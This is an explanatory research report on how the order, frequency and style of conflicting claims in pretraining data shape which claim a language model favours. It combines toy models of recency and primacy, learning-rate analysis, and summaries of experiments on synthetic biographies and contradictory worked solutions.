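# Does the order of claims in pretraining decide which one a language model believes?

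## What it means for a model to believe a claim, and how training order is set

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, called its corpus, to estimate which words come next. Any corpus of that size contains contradictory claims. For example, people change jobs, and newspapers correct errors that remain in earlier editions. When the corpus contains two answers to a question, something about training determines which one the model gives. One possible factor is the order in which the two answers appeared during training.

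Suppose forty web pages written between 2015 and 2021 list firm A as the employer of Ruth Amsel, an invented person, and four pages from 2024 list firm B. A developer trains a model on all forty-four pages, along with trillions of words about other things, and then asks it where Amsel works. The right answer is firm B, but ten times as many pages list firm A, and the last of these pages used in training may well date from 2016.

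A *claim* is a statement that gives one value for one fact, such as a person's employer. Claims *conflict* when they give different values for the same fact, whether one is false or both were true at different times. Each occurrence of a claim in the training data is an *exposure*. Ruth Amsel's case has two conflicting claims, one with forty exposures and the other with four.

### How training works

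Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token that could follow a given run of tokens. In next-token training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. If the text is "Ruth Amsel works at firm B", the adjustment raises the probability of "B" after "Ruth Amsel works at firm". Because the probabilities sum to one, the combined probability of all other continuations, including "A", falls. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true, false or out of date. A date matters only if it appears in the text, where the model can learn to connect it with the words around it.

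The program gathers many stretches of text into a batch, averages over them, and makes one update. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models reports on six openly documented models. Four of them each went through 1.1 million updates on batches of about 20 million tokens, some 22 trillion tokens per model. A page of 500 tokens makes up one part in 40,000 of such a batch. An *epoch* is one full pass through a dataset, so a second epoch exposes the model to every page again. A claim can also recur within a single epoch, either because several pages contain it or because developers deliberately repeat a source. The Pile, an open corpus, includes its Wikipedia dump three times, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues note in *Dated Data* (2024).

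The *learning rate* sets the size of each update. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up, keep it high for a long while, and lower it in a final phase, the *cooldown*, but practice varies. The four K2-Horizon models warmed up over 3,000 updates and then stayed at the peak rate until pretraining ended. The team averaged several of the last *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), started the next stage from that average, and only then lowered the rate to a tenth of the peak. Other things being equal, an exposure at a low rate changes the parameters less than one at the peak. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an extreme case, a training run on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The learning rate was zero for the last 11 of 23,852 updates, so if Ruth Amsel's newest page had appeared only in those updates,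 it would not have changed the model.

### Where order is random and where developers choose it

Developers train language models in stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual sequence: *pretraining* on a massive, varied corpus, *midtraining* on a smaller mix with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text, and *post-training* on a target dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining. Its post-training combined supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a verifier scores the outcome.

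Most language models are trained on data in random order within each stage, according to *Paloma* (2023), and *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) still describes shuffled corpora as typical. This is *shuffled training*. A number called the seed fixes the shuffle, so developers can repeat an order exactly or change it while keeping the data the same. The K2 Team ran its shared corpus in two orders, with two models on each. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers ran midtraining twice with different data-order seeds and averaged the resulting weights. If order within a stage matters much for single facts, two runs that differ only in the seed could produce models that name different employers for Ruth Amsel, and averaging their weights would blur the difference.

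Developers choose how the data changes between stages, including in *continued pretraining*, which is further next-token training of a pretrained model on new text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, continued the training of two Swiss open models this way and fixed the list of datasets for each stage before it began. In their cooldown, as the learning rate dropped, one large collection of educational web pages fell from 47.5% to 20.5% of the text-only data, while mathematics and code took a much bigger share. A claim found mainly on ordinary web pages would have become rarer at that point, while a claim found in a curated source could have had most of its exposures then. So the stage at which a claim appears tends to vary with both the kind of source and the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the benefit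 of saving specialised data for the very end depends on whether the rate is falling or constant, even when the benefit is measured only by prediction error.

Continued pretraining is known to cause *forgetting*, in which the model loses some of what it learned earlier. The usual remedy is *replay*, which means mixing in or repeating other or older text during the later training.

A model's assumptions can change when its training data changes. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the phrase "In [year] there" and looked for the first year at which the model gave more probability to "is", "are" or "will" than to "was" or "were". For OLMo 2 1B, that year was 2021 after the first pretraining stage and 2023 after the second. For the 7B version, it moved from 2022 to 2024. Counts of years and verb tenses in the two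 stages' datasets shifted in the same direction, so the model followed the new data. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the same datasets had come in the opposite order.

### Three meanings of "later"

The 2024 page about Ruth Amsel is newer than the 2016 page, but under shuffled training the dates don't affect which one comes later in training. *Chronological training* uses documents or records sorted by date, oldest first, so training order matches date order. The match is only rough for web pages, because web crawls record when a page was collected, and Fabre and colleagues point out that a page created in 2018 can still be online, and so in the crawl, years later.

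The order of claims within a prompt has a different effect from their order in training. When someone pastes two pages with conflicting claims into a question, one claim comes later, but the model's parameters don't change. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) is about how the text in a prompt competes with what the model learned in training.

### Error, change and dispute

Ruth Amsel's two employers are a case of change because both claims were true, at different times. *Memory vs. Context?* gives a public example. The statement that Argentina's men are football world champions was true from 2022 until the 2026 final, so every page that made it in 2023 was correct then but is now out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a fact as a function of time that stays constant during each holder's tenure and changes at the handover. This makes it possible to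 distinguish a model that names a former holder from one that names somebody who never held the post.

Suppose a business directory misprints her employer as firm C. That claim was never true, so adding a year to the question cannot make it right. In an open dispute, such as when historians give incompatible death tolls for the same battle, there is no agreed answer to grade the model against, so we can only measure which figure it tends to produce.

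Whether it is good for a model to believe the last claim it was trained on depends on why the claims conflict. If a person changed employers and training is chronological, the model names the current employer. If one claim is a misprint, the model gives the right answer only if the misprint came before the correction. If the claims are in dispute, the model's answer would depend on an arbitrary training order.

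### Recency, primacy and frequency

A *recency effect* is an advantage for the claim seen later in training, and a *primacy effect* is an advantage for the claim seen earlier. A *frequency effect* is an advantage for the claim seen more often. Each effect is defined with all else equal, but claims in ordinary corpora differ in almost every other way too.

Even a perfect shuffle does not separate the effects of frequency and order. If Ruth Amsel's forty-four pages are placed at random in the training run, the last one is a firm A page with probability 40/44, or about 91%, and the same is true of the first. On average, the last firm B page appears four fifths of the way through the run, and the last firm A page about 98% of the way through. So if the model answers "firm A", it has given the more frequent claim, but in ten shuffles out of eleven that claim is also the most recent.

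Older facts have also had longer to be copied, which makes the problem worse. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from repeated crawls of German academic websites, the share of web-page text new to the archive fell from 92.4% of tokens in February 2013 to 40.5% in June 2025. Part of the fall arises because a longer archive contains more text to match, and the crawls also varied in coverage. Still, well over half of the web-page text in the latest crawl was already in the archive. Removing duplicates has a limited effect because it misses near-copies. Cheng and colleagues tested which monthly version of heavily edited Wikipedia articles various models predicted best. RedPajama, whose corpus included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, did best on versions from 2019.

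Several groups suspect that this repetition is why models do worse on recent facts. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) offers it as one possible explanation for higher scores on historical and timeless questions in a French trivia test. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar idea about outdated office-holders, but acknowledge that they tested it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. The idea is plausible, but such data cannot show whether a model favored the old claim because it appeared more often or for some other reason, such as its appearing in more trustworthy sources. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to present each claim equally often, in comparable wording, and then swap which comes first.

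### How to tell which claim a model believes

In this report, a model's *belief* is the value it prefers across differently worded questions and uses in further reasoning. This definition assumes nothing about inner experience. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) similarly says that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. Researchers test for belief in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

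The test of belief that takes the least compute is to compare the probabilities of the two answers after the same question. One answer always scores higher, even when the model would have produced neither on its own. The comparison also needs a rule for names of different lengths, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Hossain and colleagues average the log-probability over tokens, and Fabre and colleagues divide by the number of characters. The alternative is free generation, where the model writes its own answer. In Fabre and colleagues' example, a question about the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in 2024, the correct answer, Charles Lee, ranks first among the listed candidates, but the model writes Steve Clifford when it answers freely.

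Paraphrased questions show whether a preference depends on one form of words. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that it does for the current year. A prompt stating a different year changed the answer to a direct question in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more demanding tests. They trained a model on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to make rough numerical estimates that depend on the planted fact only through several steps. They also argued with the model to see whether it would back down. A model can use a claim in one task and reject it in another. One trained on a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, yet could pick it out as false when asked to criticise a text.

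To illustrate the tests with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "Ruth Amsel works at", firm A's name is one token long, and firm B's is two.

| Test | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the full name | A: 0.30. B: 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 | Firm A |
| Average log-probability per token | A: −1.20. B: −0.75 | Firm B |
| Free generation, most probable token each time | "a" (0.35), leading to "a consultancy in Leeds" | Neither |
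| Five paraphrases | Three for A, two for B | Firm A, narrowly |
| Addressing a letter to her office | Firm B's street | Firm B |

The first two rows use the same probabilities but give different results because their scoring rules differ. Firm B's second token is nearly certain once its first has appeared, which raises the average. An experimenter who ran only the first test would report that the older claim won, but running only the last would give the opposite result, so neither test alone justifies saying which claim the model believes.

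Adding a date to the question can also change the answer. An *undated query* ("Who is the chief executive?") leaves the period unspecified, while a *dated query* ("As of 2024, who was the chief executive?") specifies it. Hossain and colleagues used both kinds of query to find cases in which a model favoured the former office-holder although it could also produce the newer one. These made up between 4% and 10% of the records for which the newer name was recoverable. In these cases, putting a date before the question produced the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. That figure partly reflects how the cases were selected, since a case qualified only if a dated question favoured the newer name. Still, the result shows that a model that gives an outdated answer may still have learned something of the newer claim in training.

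## What the training objective and gradient descent predict

A model can learn both of Ruth Amsel's employers and still favour one. Part of that preference follows from the *cross-entropy loss*, which training reduces. For each token in the corpus, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. The loss is zero if that probability was one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

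### The loss is lowest when probabilities match exposures

Suppose that "Ruth Amsel works at" occurs 100 times in a corpus, that "A" comes next 70 times and "B" 30 times, and that nothing earlier in the text tells the two cases apart. Write p for the probability of B, and assume for simplicity that the model gives no probability to any third name. The average loss over the 100 exposures is

L(p) = −0.7 log(1 − p) − 0.3 log p

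The slope of this curve is 0.7/(1 − p) − 0.3/p, which is negative below p = 0.3, zero at that point, and positive above it. So the loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.3, which are their shares of the exposures. The same algebra works for any split. With forty pages for firm A and four for firm B, the minimum is at 0.91 and 0.09.

Overconfidence in the majority claim increases the average loss. With natural logarithms, the minimum for a 70/30 split is 0.61, which the model reaches by giving A a probability of 0.70. If it gave A a probability of 0.99 instead, its loss would be close to zero on seventy exposures but so high on the other thirty that the average would be 1.39. However, even a model whose probabilities match the 70/30 split will name firm A every time if it always writes its most probable token.

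The loss is a sum with one term per exposure, so reordering the corpus leaves the minimum at 0.3. If two runs on the same data in different orders end with different probabilities, the difference must come from the optimisation path, the sequence of parameter values each run passed through. Such differences can arise because a run may stop well short of the minimum for a fact with only a few exposures. They can also arise because the minimum constrains only the wordings that occur in the corpus, so a model could answer an unfamiliar paraphrase differently without increasing the training loss.

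### A toy model of recency

A model with a single number is enough to show how the path can matter. Let each B claim move p a fraction r of the way towards 1, and let each A claim move it the same fraction of the way towards 0:

- after a B claim, p becomes p + r(1 − p)
- after an A claim, p becomes p − rp

If p starts at 0.5 and r = 0.02, each A claim multiplies p by 0.98, so 100 of them bring it down to 0.066. Each B claim then multiplies the gap, 1 − p, by 0.98. p is 0.49 after 30 B claims and 0.501 after 31, so 31 B claims are enough to outweigh the 100 A claims that came before them.

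If the 31 B claims come first, p ends at 0.10. If the same 131 claims come in random order, p ends at about 0.26 on average, close to B's 0.24 share of the exposures. It is slightly higher because the starting value of 0.5 still has 7% of the weight.

The recency effect comes from the weights in this sum. An exposure enters with weight r, and every later claim about the same fact multiplies that weight by 1 − r. At r = 0.02, the weight halves about every 34 claims. In *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) derive the same weights for gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss, with the learning rate in place of r. They describe ordinary training as forgetting its first batches and depending most on recent ones. In their most extreme example, each update replaces the parameters entirely, so only the last update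 affects the result.

If r falls to 0.002 before the B claims appear, 31 of them raise p only to 0.12, and B needs about 312 claims to overtake.

These numbers do not forecast what a real model will do, because the toy leaves out four features of real training. A real run processes unrelated text between two pages about Ruth Amsel, and all of that text changes the model's parameters. Claims in a real model also share parameters, so a page about her colleague could strengthen or weaken either claim. Real optimisers carry a state, such as a running average of past gradients, so one exposure affects several later steps. Finally, the toy has no repeated epochs, in which the A claims would return after the B claims. Repetition can change the outcome considerably. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), each time a network retrained on its first task, learning other tasks afterwards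 damaged its performance on that task less.

### Interference and separating cues

In the toy model, learning B always means unlearning A. In a language model, that conflict arises only when the same prompt must yield different answers. The model computes a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities. When the preceding text is identical, training on B raises B's score and lowers A's, and training on A does the reverse. Each update therefore undoes part of the other, an effect called *interference*.

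If the preceding text differs, the model computes the scores from different internal activations. In the simplest case, where only the last layer learns, an update on one prompt changes the scores for another in proportion to the overlap (inner product) between their activations. For example, one page might begin "In 2021, Ruth Amsel works at" and another "In 2024, Ruth Amsel works at". The two claims interfere almost as much as undated ones would if the year hardly changes the activations, but the model can learn both with little competition if the activations barely overlap.

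A date therefore changes the minimum of the loss as well as the path to it. The model can in principle give A a probability of one after "In 2021" and B a probability of one after "In 2024". *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) shows that a year can reduce this loss by at most the mutual information between the year and the value, given the fact. The date must come before the answer to have this effect. In "Ruth Amsel works at firm B as of 2024", the model predicts the employer before it reaches the year.

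The model can also use a source or a style to predict which claim follows. If the name of the business directory heads the page with the misprint, the model can learn to give firm C only after that heading. If there is neither a heading nor some regularity in the directory's wording, the misprint competes with the other claims about her.

Uneven dating can also make a model's answer depend on whether the question includes a year. Suppose all four firm B pages give the year before the employer, but half of the firm A pages give no year. Every undated exposure then names firm A. A model could reach the lowest possible loss by answering the dated question for 2024 with firm B and the undated question with firm A. This is one possible reason adding a date led models to name newer office-holders in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

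### Why the path depends on the order

The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with first demonstrating that simple networks drastically forget one set of data after even a small amount of training on another. Researchers called this interference *catastrophic forgetting*.

In those experiments the data changed from one phase to the next. Other work holds the data fixed and changes only the order. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reviews this work and cites a mathematical treatment by Recht and Ré (2012) and an attack described by Shumailov and colleagues (2021). The attacker can degrade or manipulate the resulting model just by reordering the training examples.

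The mathematics starts with two consecutive updates. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the current parameters, and let η be the learning rate. The update on the first batch moves the parameters by −ηg₁. Because the parameters have moved, the gradient of the second batch is now approximately

g₂ − ηH₂g₁

where H₂, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the parameters change. Taking the batches in the opposite order gives a correction of −ηH₁g₂ to the first batch's gradient instead. After both updates, the two orders have led to parameters that differ by approximately η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂). Dherin and colleagues extend this formula to whole sequences of batches, but note that the higher-order terms it leaves out seem to matter. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats the order of the data as one of the ways in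 which a network carries a memory of its training.

The toy model has the same structure. Swapping an adjacent A claim and B claim changes p immediately afterwards by r², which is a negligible 0.0004 at r = 0.02. But moving a block of 31 B claims from before 100 A claims to after them takes 3,100 swaps, all in the same direction, which together raise p from 0.10 to 0.50. In a shuffled run, most of the swaps that favour A are offset by swaps that favour B.

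LeDoux makes a similar argument for full networks. Under shuffling, the order-dependent terms point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Under a consistent order, the sum can grow in proportion to the number of steps. LeDoux tested this by training a small transformer to add numbers modulo 9,973 from 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. When every epoch used the same order, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on new pairs after 487 epochs for one order and 659 for another. With a fresh shuffle each epoch, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs.

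So order alone can determine whether a network learns a task at all. But a fixed order helped much less on an easier version of the task, where the examples covered 26.5% of the pairs. The shuffled network also succeeded there, and the networks trained in a fixed order were only about 20% faster. The experiment also differs from Ruth Amsel's case because the examples never contradicted each other and the networks saw the same order hundreds of times, whereas language-model pretraining typically makes one pass through the data.

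Theoretical results on shuffling are more reassuring for long sequences of tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models that fit one task completely before moving to the next. Under some orders, forgetting of earlier tasks never falls to zero, however long the sequence. The paper proves that under a random order with no task repeated, average forgetting approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. The proof requires that one setting of the parameters solves every task, which rules out tasks that contradict each other. The dated claims about Ruth Amsel can meet this condition, but the undated ones cannot, because no model can fit both perfectly. Shuffling the undated claims can still bring the model close to a compromise between them.

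Training order can leave traces in a model that the loss minimum doesn't predict, even after the data is no longer presented in that order. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) could still detect the original training order in a model's activations after 30 further epochs on shuffled data.

### What the learning rate changes

If the learning rate changes during training, r in the toy takes a different value at each step. The final weight of an exposure is then its own r multiplied by (1 − r) for every later step, using that step's r. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) uses the same formula for AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, where r is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The weights apply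 to whole updates, so unrelated text also dilutes a claim.

A lower learning rate gives new exposures less weight, which is why *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the learning rate an implicit importance weight on each training sample. A lower rate also protects the older claim, because new exposures displace less of what came before. In the toy run where r fell from 0.02 to 0.002 before 31 B claims, even the first A claim ends with a weight of 0.0025, compared with 0.0020 for the last B claim. Each exposure to the earlier claim therefore outweighs each exposure to the later one, which is a primacy effect.

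One schedule, between those that produce recency and those that produce primacy, has no order effect. If r is 1 for the first claim, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, p is always the plain average of the claims so far, so every exposure has the same weight. For example, 100 A claims followed by 31 B claims give p = 31/131, or about 0.24. A falling rate can thus make blocked training behave like shuffled training. Consistent with this, *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes more decay in language model training as averaging over more updates.

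Bergsma and colleagues found that early updates in real training had less influence on the final model than these weights alone imply. They attribute this to changes in the loss surface after each update, and they had to add a correction for how far into training the data appeared. The effect occurs even with shuffled data, because an early batch has more training after it than a late one.

Two other theories address the slightly different problem of where to put the best data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* analyses a model in which some features can be learned only from a limited supply of special data. At a constant learning rate, the special data pushes the model by the same total amount wherever it appears, and saving it all for the end is optimal because it then removes the most noise from earlier updates. If the rate falls linearly by more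 than about 37% and the special data is a small enough share of the total, saving it all for the end is no longer optimal, because some of it would have had a stronger effect earlier, while the rate was higher.

*How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that clean data should come last when the learning rate and batch size are constant. In its model, however, the damage from earlier noise fades as a power of the training time that follows, which is slower in the long run than the toy model's exponential decay. If conflicting claims fade in the same way, a claim about an old employer would lose influence quickly at first and then slowly.

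Neither result is a theorem about contradictions. In the first model, ordinary data never pushes the special features towards a rival value. In the second, errors average out to zero, but forty pages that list the same outdated employer all push the model in the same direction.

### Testable predictions

The toy model gives definite numbers for each kind of training. The last column matters most because it shows the two claims with equal exposures, so only their order can favour one over the other.

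| Order and rate | Final p, 100 A and 31 B | Final p, 100 A and 100 B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, r = 0.02 (average) | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| A first, then B, r = 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| B first, then A, r = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A first, then B, r falls to 0.002 for B | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If the data are shuffled, the probability the model gives a claim should follow that claim's share of the exposures, and the learning-rate schedule should not favour either claim on average. Changing the seed should seldom change the answer when one claim has a clear majority. In the toy model, the result for 100 A claims and 31 B claims varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of only about 0.025. When the claims are almost equally common, the seed could determine the answer.

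When the claims are presented in separate blocks at a constant learning rate, the later claim should win if exposures are equal, and it may win with fewer. Swapping the blocks should reverse the preference. A primacy effect would count against the toy model, which cannot produce one at a constant learning rate. It is worth looking for one because *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) reports that both early and late data affect the final model more than data from the middle of training, and LeDoux argues that order matters most while a network is still forming the relevant feature.

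When the data is blocked and the learning rate falls, the later claim's advantage should shrink as the decline gets steeper, then disappear, and eventually turn into an advantage for the earlier claim. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the claims and their order the same and change only the learning-rate schedule.

All of these order effects should weaken if each claim includes a date that the model has learned to use and the question includes the date too. Finding no recency effect with dated claims therefore doesn't rule one out for undated claims.

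## Experiments that mix contradictory claims together

Under shuffled training, the toy model predicts that a claim's probability will follow its share of the exposures. Researchers can't easily count every web page that names a real person's employer, so they test this by inventing facts, writing conflicting versions in known quantities, and training a model on the mixture. Neither version comes systematically later in training, so any consistent preference for one must have a cause other than order.

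### Invented people and known exposure counts

Many of these experiments use synthetic biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) adapts a version from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. A program creates people with unique names and assigns each a random date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city. To write a biography, it picks one sentence template for each attribute, fills in the blanks, and puts the sentences in random order. An employer template might read "[name] currently works for [company]". The model cannot work out one attribute from the others, so it has to recall each one. The experimenter can also control how often each person appears.

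The test uses templates that never appeared with that person in training, so the model can't score well by repeating a memorised sentence. Zucchet and colleagues also calculate the lowest loss a model could reach using only the overall frequency of each employer, with no information about individuals. A model that beats this baseline must have learned something about particular people. Their models reached the baseline quickly and stayed there for a while before they began to learn who worked where. This plateau was longer when there were more people and shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

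These biographies contain no contradictions. An experimenter can add one by giving the same person two employers and choosing the number and style of the biographies that name each employer.

### Do models copy the ratio or pick a winner?

Krestnikov (2026) applied the same idea to mathematics problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each of 5,000 problems appeared with two worked solutions, one correct and one wrong. In one version of the corpus, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, so each problem had exactly one wrong answer.

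Models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on this corpus, gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability. This share was below 50% partly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, it was 46.7% to 49.3%. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger corpus of the same kind, it was 49.3% to 50.7%. The models therefore roughly reproduced the even split in their training data, as expected at the loss minimum, and did not favor the correct solution.

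The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with fixed substitutions, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan". The models favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

When wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, the models usually favoured the wrong ones. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. These figures measure only how often the models favoured the wrong solution, so they do not show whether the models' probabilities matched the ratio of wrong to correct solutions. They may also include a small recency effect, because under shuffling the more frequent claim is usually also the last one seen.

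The correct answer did better in another version of the corpus, where each wrong solution contained its own random error. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, and the other 41% covered every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would have exaggerated the preference. Suppose half the pages about Ruth Amsel name firm A and the other half are spread evenly over ten other firms. A model that copies these frequencies gives firm A a probability of 0.5 and each rival 0.05. Firm A is then ten times as likely as any rival, even though its probability only matches its share of the pages. In Krestnikov's experiment, the correct solution was more probable than the wrong one in 87.4% of such one-to-one comparisons, in the same models that gave it a 59.0% share.

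Krestnikov also added more random errors per problem:

| Wrong solutions per problem | Correct share of exposures | Correct share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct solution received more than its share each time. Differences in length explain some of the excess, but among solutions of equal length the excess was still 7 to 11 points. A likely reason is that the correct solutions follow rules that the model can learn from other problems, while the random errors do not. Another test supports this explanation. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the correct solution received a share of 54% to 57% when the errors were random, but only 43% to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Krestnikov could not tell whether the lower share came from a shift towards the wrong answers or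 from less confidence in the correct one.

Predictability does not explain every result, however. One consistent false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and the correct answer still received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

The difference between scattered and consistent errors also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions, choosing the most probable token each time. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. If probability is spread across many wrong answers, the correct answer can be the most probable with well under half of the total. By the same reasoning, if ten websites copy a misprint of Ruth Amsel's employer from one directory, that misprint should compete more strongly with the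 correct name than ten unrelated misprints would.

So a model's probabilities can roughly match the ratio even when its output gives only one of the claims. Experiments with biographies also suggest that both claims affect the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave each of 1,000 invented people two contradictory biographies. Four models with up to 4 billion parameters were less certain of their final predictions after training on both biographies than after training on one per person.

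### Raising exposure in steps

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied frequency more gradually. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some of these sentences linked the person to one of two invented institutions. One member of each pair appeared with the first institution in 2 sentences and with the second in a number that varied from 2 to 28. For the other member, the two institutions were swapped. The rest of each person's 40 sentences stated a neutral fact.

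For each of the five doses, the experimenters went back to the original checkpoint and trained only its last four blocks of layers on the shuffled sentences for two epochs. They did this with three models of about 3 billion parameters and three random seeds.

The test prompt described both people in a pair and asked which one matched certain facts. Both descriptions mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help identify the right person. The experimenters then changed the shared institution and measured how each name's average log-probability per token changed. A positive score meant that the wrong person's name became more likely relative to the correct name when the prompt used the institution that training had linked more often with the wrong person.

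| Model | Score at equal exposure | Score at highest dose | Mean slope over five doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive in all nine runs. This is good evidence that frequency caused the preference, because the people, the questions and the number of sentences stayed the same while the exposure schedule changed. The same exposure counts can have very different effects in different models. At the highest dose, changing the institution multiplied the wrong name's per-token advantage by about 1.8 in Ministral but only about 1.07 in Llama.

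However, the training sentences did not contradict each other, since a person can have links to two institutions. The experiment shows that repetition strengthens the association between a name and a keyword, which probably matters when forty pages link Ruth Amsel with firm A. But no model had to choose between two employers when only one could be right.

### When a claim is too rare to learn

The rule that probabilities follow exposures assumes that the model has learned both claims. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model may learn almost nothing about a fact until its frequency passes a threshold. They trained Pythia models, an open family with many sizes, on synthetic biographies mixed with educational web pages. The biographies contained no contradictory claims.

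A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training data. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of the facts. Longer training did not remove this threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after training on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose that the lowest loss a model of capacity M can reach on web text is

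F(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers this loss by αA·M^(−α−1). The same unit spent on storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. A model that uses its capacity as well as possible will therefore store the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold, which is proportional to

1/M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it has more to gain from storing rare facts. The fitted value of α, about 0.283, predicts an exponent of 1.283. The experimenters gave groups of invented people different frequencies and measured an exponent of 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

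This threshold depends on a fact's frequency in the whole mixture, so a fixed number of exposures does not guarantee learning. In one test, the experimenters kept only 56.25% of the biographies without changing biography text's total share of the mixture. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining person appeared more often. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

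If the threshold applies to each conflicting claim separately, a small model might learn the claim on Ruth Amsel's forty firm A pages but not the one on her four firm B pages. It would then give firm B almost no probability, well below its 9% share of the exposures. A larger model might learn both employers and come closer to the ratio. No experiment here tested this directly. The threshold may also be less sharp on the open web, where facts vary in how hard they are to learn. But Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects.

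### When style breaks a tie

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) presented conflicting claims equally often to test whether writing style affects which one a model believes. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of values for date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Five biographies presented one set in one style, and five presented the other set in a different style. For example, Ruth Amsel might work at firm A in five biographies written like newspaper articles and at firm B in five written like a novel.

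The experimenters trained Llama 2 7B, which Meta had already pretrained, on both versions for five epochs. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to short test sentences such as "Ruth Amsel worked for firm A" and "Ruth Amsel worked for firm B". The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the value from the first style a higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

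| First style | Second style | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2 |
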